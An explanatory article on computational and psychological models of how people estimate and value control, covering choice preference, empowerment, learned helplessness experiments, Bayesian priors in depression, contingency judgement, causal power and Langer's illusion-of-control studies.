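# Computational models of how people estimate and value control

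## Control, controllability and value

In psychology and neuroscience, control is the degree to which what happens next depends on what an agent (a person, animal or machine that acts) does. Someone turning a tap has a great deal of control over the water but none over the weather. People estimate how much control they have, sometimes badly, and they often seek out situations that give them control even when it brings no extra reward. Computational models try to describe both behaviors precisely, using equations or a program that takes what a person has seen and done so far and predicts their next judgment or choice.

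Someone buying a raffle ticket may prefer to pick her own from the box, even though she knows that every ticket has the same chance of winning. How do people learn how much control a situation gives them, and why would they want control that doesn't improve their chances?

Preferences like hers appear in experiments. Bown, Read and Summers (2002), in *The lure of choice*, found that people were more likely to end up with a given item when it was offered as one of a pair to choose between than when it was offered alone. They found the same effect in a version of the Monty Hall game, in which a contestant picks a door, learns that one of the others hides no prize, and may then switch. With four doors, people were more likely to switch if they could first opt for the two remaining doors and choose between them afterwards than if they had to name one immediately.

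However, a model that assumes everyone always likes choosing is wrong. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, showed 152 people four identical-looking chocolates, told them the flavours might differ, and let them either pick one or have one picked at random. Only 31% wanted to pick.

### States, actions, outcomes and expected value

Most models of control describe experience in terms of states, actions, outcomes and rewards. A state is the situation the agent is in, an action is something it can do there, and an outcome is the situation or reward that follows. A reward is something the agent wants, expressed as a number. It is usually money in experiments on people, and food or drink in experiments on animals. The expected value of an action is the average reward it would bring over many repetitions, calculated by multiplying each possible reward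 by its probability and adding the results. A ticket in a 200-ticket lottery with a single €100 prize has an expected value of 50 cents, regardless of who picked it.

An experiment in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, 2023) has all of these parts. In the opening state of each trial, the 58 participants had two actions. The "free" action led to a screen where they chose between two abstract images, and the "forced" action led to a screen where the computer chose the image for them. Each image paid out with a fixed probability that participants had learned in a training phase. The best free image was as likely to pay out as the forced one, so the highest expected value was the same on both routes.

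People took the free route on 64% of trials. In one block, the forced image always gave a reward, while one of the free images always gave a reward and the other never did. People who chose freely in that block won 98.9% of the time instead of 100%, because they occasionally picked the wrong image.

The researchers tested a second group of 36 people, keeping the best free image's chance of paying at 75% and raising the forced image's chance in steps. The share of free choices fell from 68% to 49% and then 39%. The estimated break-even point was a forced image that paid 88% of the time, so being able to choose was worth about 13 percentage points of winning probability to these people on average.

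### Entropy and mutual information

Expected value measures how good an action's outcomes are, not how much they depend on the action. That dependence is usually measured with a quantity from information theory.

Entropy is how unpredictable an outcome is, in bits. If outcome *o* has probability p(o), the entropy is

H(O) = −Σ p(o) log₂ p(o),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. A fair coin has two outcomes at ½ each, and the formula gives 1 bit. A two-headed coin gives 0, since nothing about it is in doubt. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives about 0.47 bits, and four equally likely outcomes give 2.

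Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another. For actions A and outcomes O it is

I(A;O) = H(O) − H(O|A),

where H(O|A) is the entropy that remains, on average, once one knows the action. Suppose a woman puts a coin on a table behind a screen, and a friend has to guess which side is up. She decides on heads or tails at random, half the time each, so the friend starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If she lays the coin down carefully, learning her decision tells him everything, and the mutual information between her action and the outcome is 1 bit. Now suppose that she tosses the coin instead, and that her only decision is which hand to use. Learning the hand tells him nothing, and the mutual information is 0. In between, she lays the coin down on a wobbly table and it flips over one time in ten. About 0.47 bits of doubt remain after he learns her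 decision, so the mutual information is about 0.53.

But if she lays the coin heads up every time, the outcome has no entropy and the mutual information is also 0, even though she could have laid it tails up. Mutual information depends on how often she takes each action as well as on what the actions do. A measure of the control she *could* exercise has to account for this. Empowerment, one of the best-known measures, does so by taking the maximum mutual information over all the possible frequencies with which she might take each action.

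### What people mean by control

Skinner (1996), in *A guide to constructs of control*, analysed more than 100 terms that psychologists had used for control and related concepts, and sorted them partly by whether they concern objective control, subjective control or experiences of control. The value that people place on control is a fourth concept, and all four are easy to confuse.

Controllability is the degree to which an agent's actions determine what happens next in an environment. It is a property of the environment and doesn't depend on what the agent believes. Perceived control is the agent's estimate of controllability, which may be wrong.

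*Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability* (Raab, Foord and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the gap between perceived control and controllability with a girl whose parents give her dessert when she behaves well at dinner. She behaves well at a friend's house too, assuming the same rule applies, but every meal there ends with dessert. Her perceived control is high, although she has no control over dessert there. She would have to misbehave sometimes to discover this, because she gets dessert every time she behaves well.

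Adults make similar errors. In a task run by Leotti and Delgado, participants tended to perceive control even though the money they won did not depend on their responses, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions…*. Such ratings are harder to interpret than they look. Across 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, Klusowski and colleagues found that people who chose among equivalent options rarely thought they were more likely to win than people who had no choice. So a person might report "control" because she made the choice, without believing that it improved her odds.

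Perceived control also differs from the sense of agency, which Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, describes as the feeling of control over actions and their consequences. People have this feeling when they act, whereas perceived control can be a judgement about a situation in which they have not yet acted. Someone who presses the call button just as the lift doors open may briefly feel that she opened them, while knowing that the lift was already on its way.

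The value an agent places on control can differ from the other three. *Born to Choose* (Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner, 2010), a review of the evidence that people need control, distinguishes the desire for control from the perception of it. It also cites a survey of 823 people about healthcare in which 95.6% called having choices extremely important, but only 30.3% said the same of making them. Many of these people evidently wanted the power to decide but would have been happy not to use it.

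Control can have different kinds of value. It has instrumental value when the agent wants it for what it leads to. It has cached value when the agent has learned and stored a value for it from past rewards, and this value can persist after the rewards stop. It has intrinsic value when the agent values it apart from any other reward it brings or has brought.

The woman at the raffle could fit any of these descriptions, since she would reach into the box in each case. She may suspect, despite what the seller says, that the tickets at the bottom are luckier. She may have learned from a lifetime of picking her own fruit that picking gets better results, and applied that lesson to the raffle, where it doesn't hold. Or she may just like to pick.

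Munuera and colleagues point out that when people prefer to choose out of curiosity, exploration or a wish for variety, choice is a means to something else, so the preference should fade once there is nothing left to find out. In their blocks with medium and high chances of reward, the preference for the free route held steady from trial to trial. This is evidence against curiosity, but much weaker evidence against cached value, which can persist after the rewards that produced it are gone. Tests of intrinsic value also need to rule out cached value.

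### Control as a basic need

The claim that people want control for its own sake goes back at least to the psychologist Robert White. For much of the first half of the twentieth century, drive theory explained behaviour as a way to reduce drives such as hunger and thirst. As Deci and Ryan (2000) recount, it did not explain curiosity, play or fiddling with objects well, because these reduce no obvious drive.

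White's 1959 paper in *Psychological Review* proposed that people have a fundamental drive for competence, which he called "effectance". Harvard University's short biography, *Robert Winthrop White*, describes this proposal as his most famous contribution. In a passage reproduced on the website CYC-Net, White considers how a child learns to grasp, handle and let go of things. The child keeps practising even though the skill cannot serve hunger or any other primary drive until it is almost perfected. White concluded that the practice satisfies "an intrinsic need to deal with the environment".

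Half a century later, Leotti and colleagues argued that the need for control is biological and innate, comparing it to hunger and the exercise of choice to eating. As evidence, they cite findings that pigeons, monkeys and people all prefer an option that leads to a further choice, even when the expected value is the same and the extra choice takes effort. They also cite a finding that four-month-old infants react badly when an experimenter breaks the link between their actions and a reward, even if the reward keeps coming.

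The infant finding is suggestive, but the infants had learned that link before they lost it, and four months is long enough to learn that acting usually gets results. The finding shows that the preference appears early, not that it is unlearned. Bown and colleagues offer a more modest explanation of the choice experiments, that people favour choice by a rule of thumb that is very reliable in the natural world but much less so in one that marketers have built.

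### Four rooms

Saying that one situation offers more control than another assumes that control can be measured. Four imaginary rooms show why measuring it is hard. Each room has some buttons, and pressing one is the only possible action. The agent knows how its room works. The outcomes are numbered 1 to 4, but the numbers are only labels, so outcome 4 is no better than outcome 1.

| Room | Actions | Where they lead |
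|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | One leads to outcome 1, the other to outcome 2, with certainty |
| B | 4 | All four lead to outcome 1 |
| C | 2 | One leads to outcome 1 or 2, the other to outcome 3 or 4, each at even odds |
| D | 3 | Two lead to outcome 1, one leads to outcome 2 |

Which room gives the most control? Room B has the most buttons, but it makes no difference which one the agent presses. Room C has the most possible outcomes, but an agent there who wants outcome 3 can only press the second button, which may produce outcome 4 instead. An agent in Room A who wants outcome 2 can be sure of getting it. The agent in Room C can still choose between {1, 2} and {3, 4} as surely as the agent in Room A chooses between 1 and 2, though chance determines which outcome in the chosen pair occurs.

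Monetary value doesn't settle which room is more controllable either. Suppose outcomes 1 and 3 pay €10 and the others pay nothing. Both buttons in Room C then have an expected value of €5, so choosing between them is pointless, while the right button in Room A is worth €10. If outcomes 3 and 4 pay instead, the right button in Room C is worth a certain €10 and neither button in Room A pays anything. The usefulness of control depends on what the agent wants, but a measure of controllability should presumably stay the same when those wants change.

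Room D offers the same outcomes as Room A, each with certainty, but has an extra button. One can argue that the extra button changes nothing, so the two rooms give equal control. One can also argue that Room D gives less control, because some of the choices there make no difference to the outcome.

*Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios* (Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock, 2023) takes the second view, measuring control as the share of all pairs of options that lead to different outcomes. Room A has one pair, which differs, so it scores 100%. Room D has three pairs, two of which differ, so it scores 67%. Room B scores 0%. The measure was made for options with fixed outcomes, but if applied to Room C, it would score 100%, because the two buttons there never produce the same result.

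Cramer and colleagues told several hundred students that they would have to fill in boxes with crosses for either 2 or 20 minutes, depending on which of several options they picked. Each option was labelled A or B. One letter meant the short task and the other the long one, but nobody told them which was which. The students rated their control over the duration from 0 to 100%, some before picking and some after.

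Two different options, the closest match to Room A, got average ratings of 26% and 27%, while two identical options got 3% and 13%. Four identical options (Room B) got 22% and 26%, and the match for Room D got 19% and 25%. Whether the options differed reliably affected ratings only when there were two options.

These numbers are rough because they come from a single question, with some 20 to 30 students in each group and widely varying ratings. Still, the students rated four options that all do the same thing about as highly as two that do different things.

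The low ratings for two different options are easier to defend. A student who doesn't know which letter means the short task affects the outcome by picking, but she can't use that effect to get what she wants. Any formal measure of control has to either count this as control or exclude it. Instrumental divergence, which compares the outcome distributions of the available actions, and empowerment both assign values to all four rooms, but they differ on Room D.

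## Learned helplessness as a prior belief about control

People entering a new situation have to guess how much control it offers. In a Bayesian model this guess is a prior, and each new observation revises it. The girl who earns her dessert at home brings a high prior to her friend's house and overestimates her control there. People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that nothing they do will help when something would. Psychologists have long used this mistake to explain learned helplessness, the failure of people and animals to escape something unpleasant after an earlier period when they could not escape.

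### The yoked design

Two graduate students, Russell Leaf and J. Bruce Overmier, discovered learned helplessness by accident in the 1960s. *From helplessness to controllability* (2023) recounts that they had put dogs through 64 trials in which a tone came with an electric shock. Most of these dogs later failed to learn to escape a shock by jumping a small hurdle, though other dogs learned this easily.

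But the dogs had both received many shocks and been unable to stop them. Steven Maier and Martin Seligman, students in the same laboratory, separated the two with a design that Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan (2008), in *Psychiatry*, describe using three rats. The "master" rat gets shocks at random times and can end each one, usually by turning a wheel. The "yoked" rat gets the same shocks, which stop when the master's stop, whatever the yoked rat does. The third rat gets no shocks. All three then go into a shuttlebox, where a rat can end each shock by running to the other side. Only the yoked rat fails to learn this.

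The master and yoked rats receive the same shocks, at the same times and for the same duration, so the amount of shock can't explain why only the master rats learn to escape. Practice at escaping might have helped the master rats, which would also produce this gap, so the experiment includes rats that receive no shocks. Since these rats learn to escape too, the yoked rats must be doing worse than normal.

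In *Learned Helplessness*, Maier and Seligman (1976) describe their 1967 experiment with three groups of eight dogs. The master dogs could stop shocks by pressing a panel with their noses, while the yoked dogs received the same shocks but could not stop them. A day later, six of the eight yoked dogs failed completely to escape in the shuttlebox. Of about 150 dogs given inescapable shocks between 1965 and 1969, roughly a third later escaped normally, while about 5% of dogs with no earlier shocks failed to learn to escape. Rats given inescapable shocks showed little deficit when they had to press a lever once to escape, but a large one when they had to press it three times.

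Maier and Seligman argued that the yoked animals had learned that outcomes were independent of their behaviour and had carried this expectation into the new task. A Bayesian model represents such an expectation as a prior, but the model must also specify what the prior is over, and therefore exactly what a helpless animal believes.

### Control as reliability

The neuroscientists Quentin Huys and Peter Dayan proposed in 2009 that helplessness is a prior belief about how reliably actions produce outcomes. Their 2008 paper with Joshua Vogelstein presents a simple version of the idea and the definitions of control that the three judged inadequate.

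Huys and colleagues begin with the intuition that someone has more control if repeating an action keeps producing the same outcome, so control is high when the entropy of each action's outcomes is low. They point out that this definition is too simple, because an agent has very little control if all its actions lead to the same outcome with certainty. For example, the four identical buttons in Room B have an outcome entropy of zero.

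It is also not enough for different actions to reliably produce different outcomes. Suppose a rat can switch a light on and off, ring a bell and open a food tray, but can't stop the shocks. Few people would say that it had much control, because it can't bring about the one outcome it cares about. Huys and colleagues nevertheless built their model on the first definition, "for reasons of mathematical expediency".

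### A model of slot machines

In the model, actions are slot machines and outcomes are payouts. The agent doesn't know how any machine pays and has to learn by playing. After it has played machine *a* a total of N(a) times, and received payout *r* on N(r,a) of them, its predicted probability of getting *r* next time is

P(r) = [α / (α + N(a))] × B(r) + N(r,a) / (α + N(a)).

B(r) is the distribution of payouts the agent expects from a machine it has never tried. Huys and colleagues make it flat, so that every payout is equally likely. The parameter α sets how much weight this distribution gets relative to experience, as if the agent had already seen α pulls whose payouts matched it exactly.

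If α is 0, the agent assumes that a machine will always pay what it paid first. If α is infinite, the agent learns nothing from past payouts. Suppose payouts run from 1 to 5 and a new machine pays 5 on the first pull. An agent with α = 0.1 puts the chance of another 5 at 93%. An agent with α = 10 puts it at 27%, barely above the initial 20%. Huys and colleagues define the control parameter as γ = −log α, so that higher values mean more control. With natural logarithms, γ is about 2.3 for α = 0.1 and about −2.3 for α = 10.

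Room B is less of a problem here than it might seem, because each machine's payouts are independent of the others'. An agent that believes machines are reliable therefore also believes that they mostly differ from one another. The model cannot represent a belief that every action reliably leads to the same outcome.

The prior affects what the agent should do. Huys and colleagues illustrate this with two machines. One has paid 2 twice and 4 three times, an average of 3.2. The other is untried and has an expected payout of 3. With one pull left, the agent should play the familiar machine whatever its prior. With two pulls left, it may be worth trying the new one first, because the agent can stay if it pays well and switch back if it doesn't.

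In an example with α = 0.1, the first pull of the new machine pays 3 on average. If it pays 4 or 5, the agent expects 3.91 or 4.82 from it next time and stays. If it pays 1, 2 or 3, the agent returns to the familiar machine, which it expects to pay 3.20. The five payouts are equally likely, so the second pull is worth (3 × 3.20 + 3.91 + 4.82) / 5 = 3.66, and the two pulls together are worth 6.66. Starting with the familiar machine is worth only 6.39, because the agent would learn almost nothing from one more pull of it.

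With α = 10, even a payout of 5 raises the agent's estimate of the new machine only to 3.18. Its estimate of the familiar machine is 3.07, so the agent gains little by finding a good new machine.

| | α = 0.1 (belief in control) | α = 10 (little belief in control) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payout, familiar machine | 3.20 | 3.07 |
| Expected payout, new machine | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| New machine after it has paid 5 once | 4.82 | 3.18 |
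| Two pulls, new machine first | 6.66 | 6.09 |
| Two pulls, familiar machine first | 6.39 | 6.14 |

A belief in control makes exploring worthwhile. An agent without this belief is right not to explore, given what it believes, but it then gets few chances to find out that it is wrong. A yoked rat in the shuttlebox would be in the same position if its earlier shocks had taught it that actions have unpredictable results.

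### Depressed patients in a casino

Huys and colleagues tested the model on 17 healthy people and 15 patients with major depression. Participants imagined a casino with 100 rooms. In each room, they made eight choices between slot machines that paid 0 to 9 points. A new machine appeared whenever they had tried all those on the screen, so they could always choose an untried one. Payouts were very noisy in the first 50 rooms and fairly reliable in the other 50, so everyone went from low control to high control, as the yoked rats had.

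Depression complicates the test because it often involves anhedonia, a reduced ability to enjoy things. Someone who doesn't care about points will also fail to pursue good machines, whatever they believe about control. To separate the effects of reward sensitivity from those of beliefs about control, the researchers added a second task in which participants chose 300 times between two stacks of cards. They used this task to estimate each person's sensitivity to reward, then used the casino task to estimate the person's prior on control.

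On average, the control model gave a probability of 0.54 to the machine the participant picked. Guessing would have given 0.37, and a simple learning rule, which moves its estimate of a machine towards each new payout, gave 0.48. Both models had two adjustable parameters, so the control model's better fit did not come from having more of them. But unlike the simple rule, it both included a prior on control and planned ahead, and the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

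Participants who scored higher on a hopelessness questionnaire behaved as if they expected machines to be less reliable, especially in the second half. Those who reported more anhedonia were less sensitive to reward. Both results matched the researchers' predictions. However, nobody started in the reliable rooms, so the experiment had no equivalent of the master rat and can't show that the noisy rooms lowered anyone's prior. The more hopeless participants may already have had a low prior when they arrived.

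Huys and colleagues also drew a straight line through a plot of the two estimates to separate patients from healthy people. It correctly classified 83% of participants, including 69% of the patients and 94% of the healthy group. These percentages match 9 of 13 patients and 16 of 17 healthy people, which suggests that two patients are missing from the analysis. Calling everyone healthy would have been right for 57% of those 30 people. The researchers report no test of the line on anyone outside the sample, and a line fitted to 30 people will usually classify new people less accurately.

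The patients were also older than the healthy participants and, for ethical reasons, played without pay. Huys and colleagues report that their results held when they adjusted for age and when they analyzed the patients alone. They could not tell whether a low prior on control is specific to depression, because they tested no other disorder.

### Rare rewards or lost control

When people can't control a situation, their efforts usually also go unrewarded. *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence* (Teodorescu and Erev, 2014) argued that people give up because trying rarely works, rather than because they lack control. In the experiment, 120 students pressed keys on a grid 100 times. They lost 1 point for pressing a new key and sometimes earned 11, while pressing an old key left their score unchanged. Depending on the group, new keys earned the 11 points 10%, 20% or 100% of the time.

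Half of the students played the game as described. The other half were yoked to a partner for the first 50 presses. They got a reward whenever the partner did, whichever key they pressed, but they still lost a point for each new key. They had normal control for the last 50 presses.

Classic helplessness appeared only in the middle condition, where new keys produced a reward 20% of the time. Students who had control throughout kept trying new keys on about 70% of presses, while yoked students fell to about 40% and largely stayed there after regaining control. When new keys always produced a reward, the yoked students recovered at once. When new keys produced a reward 10% of the time, both groups fell to about 40%.

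This last result is hard to explain by control alone, since new keys were still worth pressing on average. Teodorescu and Erev's explanation is that people rely on a few remembered experiences. Someone who recalls three earlier tries, each with a 10% chance of reward, will remember no reward 73% of the time. However, the average gain from a new key was only 0.1 points in this condition, against 1.2 points when keys were rewarded 20% of the time. Students who stopped exploring gave up very little, and a mild dislike of losing points would be enough to stop them.

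Teodorescu and Erev also measured perceived control, which did not vary with exploration. Students' ratings of their own control hardly differed between conditions. An indirect measure, based on predicting another player's results, differed between yoked students and the rest only when new keys always gave a reward, the condition in which helplessness didn't last. Still, ratings that are nearly the same for people who had control and people who lacked it are a weak test of whether beliefs about control matter.

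Hew and Bramley (2026), in *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, got a different answer with a more complicated game. Their 93 participants watched three sliders that influenced one another and tried to keep one of them inside a target zone by moving either of the other two. They earned 5 points for each step the slider was in the zone and lost 1 for each intervention. In three training rounds, half of the participants had sliders with steady links and little noise, while the rest had sliders with weak, randomly varying links and much more noise. Everyone then had the steady sliders in three test rounds. The researchers also varied the size of the target zone to make rewards more or less common.

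People who had trained with low control made about 4.6 fewer interventions in the test rounds (p = 0.010). The size of the target zone made no detectable difference (p = 0.70).

Hew and Bramley's design is closer to Huys and Dayan's idea of control than the yoked design is. Low control meant that acting had unreliable effects, whereas a yoked rat's actions have no effect on the shocks. But the low-control participants also had less success in training. From the counts that Hew and Bramley report, about 17% to 28% of interventions were followed by a reward in the high-control groups, compared with 5% to 10% in the low-control groups. Teodorescu and Erev could reply that people stopped acting because acting had seldom been rewarded. However, a large target zone also made rewards roughly twice as common, and people didn't act more often.

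Adding people's ratings of control, along with four other measures, did not help Hew and Bramley predict how often those people would act. If a prior on control drives helplessness, people apparently cannot report it when asked. Some studies have found that depressed people judge their control more accurately than others do, which is hard to explain if their prior is simply too low.

### A prior shared across tasks

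Learned helplessness carries over from one situation to another, so a prior that explains it should too. Granwald, Dayan and colleagues (2025), in *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour*, tested this with 279 people and two games. In one, a robber demanded the tips the player had earned that night, and the player could hand them over or fight. In the other, a factory machine was breaking down, and the player could let it break or pay for a repair that might not work. Each robber and machine had its own chance of being beaten or repaired, which the player could learn only by trying, over four to eight encounters.

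The prior in this model is a belief about how likely an action is to succeed, with a mean and a degree of uncertainty. Suppose a robber demands the 100 points a player is carrying, and fighting him costs 45. Fighting is worth it if the chance of winning is above 45%. A player whose prior mean is 60%, with the weight of four earlier fights, starts by fighting. One defeat lowers her estimate to 48%, and she fights again. A second lowers it to 40%, and she gives up. Another player, whose prior mean is 40%, hands over the points every time and learns nothing about the robber, even if he would have won nine fights out of ten.

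A model with a single prior for both games explained people's choices better than one with a separate prior for each. People with an optimistic prior in one session also tended to have one about two weeks later, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.75 (1 would mean perfect agreement). These results support the idea that people have a general expectation about whether acting will help.

But the prior may be an expectation about something other than control. Both games offer a choice between a certain loss and a gamble, and the model has no term for risk attitude, so someone who dislikes gambling would look pessimistic in both. This prior also differs from the one in the casino. A player who is sure that fighting will fail has a very pessimistic prior in the robber game, but her α would be low because fighting always has the same result. Helplessness could therefore come from either of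 two separate beliefs, that actions are unreliable or that they don't work.

The link between priors and mood was weak. Granwald and colleagues expected people with optimistic priors to report more positive emotion, but the correlation was 0.12 in the first block, 0.03 in the second and 0.23 at the follow-up. The first correlation was no longer statistically significant after the researchers excluded three people who had failed attention checks. The study shows that a prior can be general and fairly stable, but not that uncontrollable events lower it, because no participant experienced a loss of control.

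### Passivity as the default

In *Learned helplessness at fifty*, Maier and Seligman (2016) reversed their earlier account of what yoked animals learn, writing that "the original theory got it backwards". They argued that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged unpleasant events, and that animals instead learn that they have control. Passivity depends on serotonin-producing cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, part of the brainstem, whose activity inhibits escape. The medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, detects control and quiets these cells. With experience, this pathway can come to carry an expectation of control.

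On this account, the master rat is the one that learns in the three-rat experiment, not the yoked rat. The yoked rat is passive because passivity is the normal reaction to a long series of shocks, and nothing has switched that reaction off. The master has had the same shocks, but it has also learned that turning the wheel stops them. The unshocked rat escapes because it has not had enough shocks to become passive. A prior on control can still describe what the master learns, but the yoked rat need not have acquired any belief.

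The original theory and its revision both predict that experience of control protects an animal afterwards, and it does. Rats that first had escapable shocks don't show the usual effects of inescapable shocks a week later. The case for the revision therefore rests more on evidence about brain circuits than on behaviour.

The revision doesn't explain away the casino results, because patients had to pick a machine on every turn, and a tendency towards passivity can't account for which ones they picked. It is a stronger alternative explanation in tasks where people can choose to do nothing. *Depression Levels Are Associated with Reduced Capacity to Learn to Actively Avoid* (2025) reports that young adults with more depressive symptoms were slower to learn to avoid something unpleasant by acting, but no worse at learning to avoid it by holding back. A belief that nothing one does matters should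 have impaired both, because learning to hold back also involves noticing that one's behaviour makes a difference. A pull towards passivity would impair only the first. The difference between the two might be smaller than it looks, because participants in general found holding back easier, which left less room for those with more symptoms to do worse.

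## Contingency judgement and the illusion of control

After acting in a new situation, people have to estimate how much control they have from their successes and failures. Psychologists have mostly studied this with very simple tasks, such as one in which people choose whether to press a button and a light sometimes comes on.

Suppose a woman does this for 40 trials, pressing on half of them.

| | Light on | Light off | Chance of light |
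|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Did not press | 13 | 7 | 65% |

The usual measure of her control is the contingency, ΔP, which is the probability of the outcome when she acts minus its probability when she doesn't:

ΔP = P(light | press) − P(light | no press) = 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15.

ΔP is 1 if the light comes on whenever she presses and never otherwise, 0 if pressing makes no difference, and negative if pressing makes the light less likely. Calculating it requires both rows of the table, because the top row alone makes the button appear to work four times in five.

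Even a correct calculation can mislead, because a sample can show a contingency that isn't there. If the light came on 72.5% of the time whether or not the person pressed, the two rows would still differ by three or more lights in over a third of such sessions.

### From contingency to causal power

Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, argued that ΔP can't be what people are trying to estimate. The sun rises after the rooster crows and not at other times, so ΔP is high, but nobody thinks the rooster makes the sun rise. A ΔP of zero can also be uninformative. Cheng once had an allergy test in which the doctor scratched her back and put a different food on each scratch. Hives came up at every spot because she was allergic to scratching. The foods had a ΔP of zero, but the doctor couldn't conclude that they were safe for her to eat, since no food could have made hives more likely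 than they already were.

Cheng proposed that people estimate causal power, the probability that a cause would produce the effect if nothing else did. For a cause that makes the effect more likely,

power = ΔP / (1 − P(effect | no cause)).

The denominator is the share of cases in which the effect would not have occurred anyway, since the cause can make a visible difference only in those cases. The woman's light stayed off on 35% of the trials without a press, so the power of her button is 0.15 / 0.35, or about 0.43. The formula assumes that whatever else turns the light on is equally active whether or not she presses.

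Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Structure and strength in causal induction*, illustrate the difference between ΔP and causal power with mice. In one experiment, 30 of 60 untreated mice express a gene, and 36 of 60 do after an injection. In another, 54 of 60 untreated mice express the gene, and all 60 do after an injection. ΔP is 0.1 both times. But the first chemical seems to have changed only 6 of the 30 mice it could have changed, a power of 0.2, while the second seems to have changed all 6 it could have, a power of 1.

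Neither ΔP nor causal power matches people's ratings consistently. Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared both measures with published data, using one adjustable parameter to account for how people use the rating scale. In Buehner and Cheng's data, the correlations with people's ratings were 0.89 for ΔP and 0.88 for causal power. In Lober and Shanks's data, they were 0.98 and 0.58.

When ΔP is zero, people give higher ratings if the effect is common than if it is rare, which matters for the illusion of control. Neither ΔP nor causal power predicts this difference, because both are zero in all these cases, except that causal power is undefined when the effect always occurs.

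### Is there a link at all?

Griffiths and Tenenbaum propose that people often judge whether a causal link exists, rather than how strong it is. In their model, a learner compares two hypotheses, that the cause has no effect and that it has some effect, by how probable each makes the data.

A simple version takes the woman's 40 trials and compares one shared chance of light with two separate chances, one for pressing and one for not pressing. She doesn't know these chances, so she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior) and averages over them. The average probability of any particular sequence with *k* lights in *n* trials is then

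1 / [(n + 1) × C(n,k)],

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to arrange *k* lights among *n* trials. The shared chance has to account for 29 lights in 40 trials, while the separate chances account for 16 in 20 and 13 in 20. The odds in favour of separate chances are

[41 × C(40,29)] / [21 × C(20,16) × 21 × C(20,13)] ≈ 0.57 to 1.

These data therefore count slightly against control, although ΔP is positive. The control hypothesis allows the light to have different probabilities with and without a button press, so it spreads its predictions over many possible results, including ones where the button keeps the light off. This leaves less probability for the results that occurred.

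A learner who starts out 50% sure of having control ends at 36%. One who starts at 80% (odds of 4 to 1) ends at about 70% (odds of 2.3 to 1). Both have seen the same lights and reasoned equally well, but if the button does nothing, the second learner has an illusion of control.

When people are asked about something that might produce an effect, Griffiths and Tenenbaum's own measure, causal support, differs only in assuming that the possible cause can't make the effect less likely. Let w₀ be the chance that background causes turn the light on, and w₁ the chance that a press does. The light then comes on after a press with probability w₀ + w₁ − w₀w₁. Causal support is the logarithm of the odds for this hypothesis against one in which the press does nothing, again averaged over all values of w₀ and w₁.

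On the woman's data these odds are about 1.35 to 1 in favour of a link, because the hypothesis no longer assigns probability to a button that does harm. The learner who began 80% confident in a link now becomes 84% confident. With data this weak, an assumption about which way a button can work is enough to reverse the conclusion.

Causal support had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 with the two sets of ratings, higher than ΔP or causal power. It also grows with the amount of data, as it should. If an effect follows a cause half the time and never occurs without it, ΔP and causal power are both 0.5 whether there are 4 trials of each kind or 50, but 50 trials are much stronger evidence that the link is real.

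### Langer's lottery tickets

The illusion of control is the judgement that one controls an outcome that is independent of one's actions. The psychologist Ellen Langer made the idea famous in 1975 with experiments whose outcomes depended only on chance. In the best known, some people chose their own lottery ticket and others received one at random. Monson, James and colleagues (2024) report in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* that those who chose their ticket were twice as likely to refuse to sell it back, and on average asked for $8.67, compared with $1.96 among those given one.

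*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) reviews another of her experiments, in which some people learned the three numbers on their ticket one at a time over several days and others learned them all at once. Before the draw, everyone could swap their ticket for one in a lottery with plainly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept their ticket, compared with 32% of the rest.

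These findings show what people will give up for a ticket, and Langer took them as evidence of what people believe. But someone who chose her ticket can want a high price for it because she would hate to see it win for somebody else. The effect has also been hard to reproduce. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) quotes a 1995 article in which Kühberger and colleagues reported four failed attempts to replicate findings of this kind and said they could find no published replication of the ticket experiment.

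Later researchers asked people directly about their beliefs. In the last of the 17 experiments by Klusowski and colleagues, 598 people learned that a $1 prize had been placed at random in one of three boxes, and estimated each box's chance of holding it. Of those who had picked a box, 19% gave unequal chances, compared with 36% of those who had been assigned one, so choosing didn't make people's estimates less rational.

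Monson and colleagues repeated this with 3,064 people, after checking that they understood the task. The share who gave the three identical boxes unequal chances was 22.0% after choosing a box, 22.2% after receiving one, and 20.7% before either. People who scored higher on a superstition questionnaire or had more gambling problems did this more often. Roughly a fifth of adults apparently believe the boxes' chances differ, and letting them choose a box doesn't make this more common. Langer also attributed the illusion to competition, familiarity and involvement, which the box experiments hardly test.

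### A light that comes on regardless

The button-and-light task provides a different kind of evidence, because people see many outcomes before they judge. In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson gave it to students whom a questionnaire had classed as mildly depressed or not depressed. On each of 40 trials, students could press a button or not, and then a green light came on or stayed off. Afterwards they rated their control over the light from 0 to 100.

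In some problems the light came on equally often whether or not the student pressed, 75% of the time in one and 25% in another. Students who were not depressed overestimated their control when the light came on often. In another experiment with money at stake, they overestimated it more when they were winning than when they were losing.

A good estimator would do much of this. If a student presses on half of the trials and sees exactly the programmed proportion of lights, causal support gives the following results.

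| | Light on 75% of the time | Light on 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Odds for control | 0.54 to 1 | 0.21 to 1 |
| Began at 80%, ends at | 68% | 46% |
| Began at 50%, ends at | 35% | 17% |

The common light leaves a stronger belief in control because the button has fewer chances to fail. When the light comes on 25% of the time, most presses come when it would otherwise have stayed off, so a working button would have had many chances to turn it on. Cheng's hives were the extreme case of a common light. The comparison of one chance with two free chances can't explain the difference, since it gives 0.33 to 1 in both problems. To explain it, the learner has to assume that pressing can only help.

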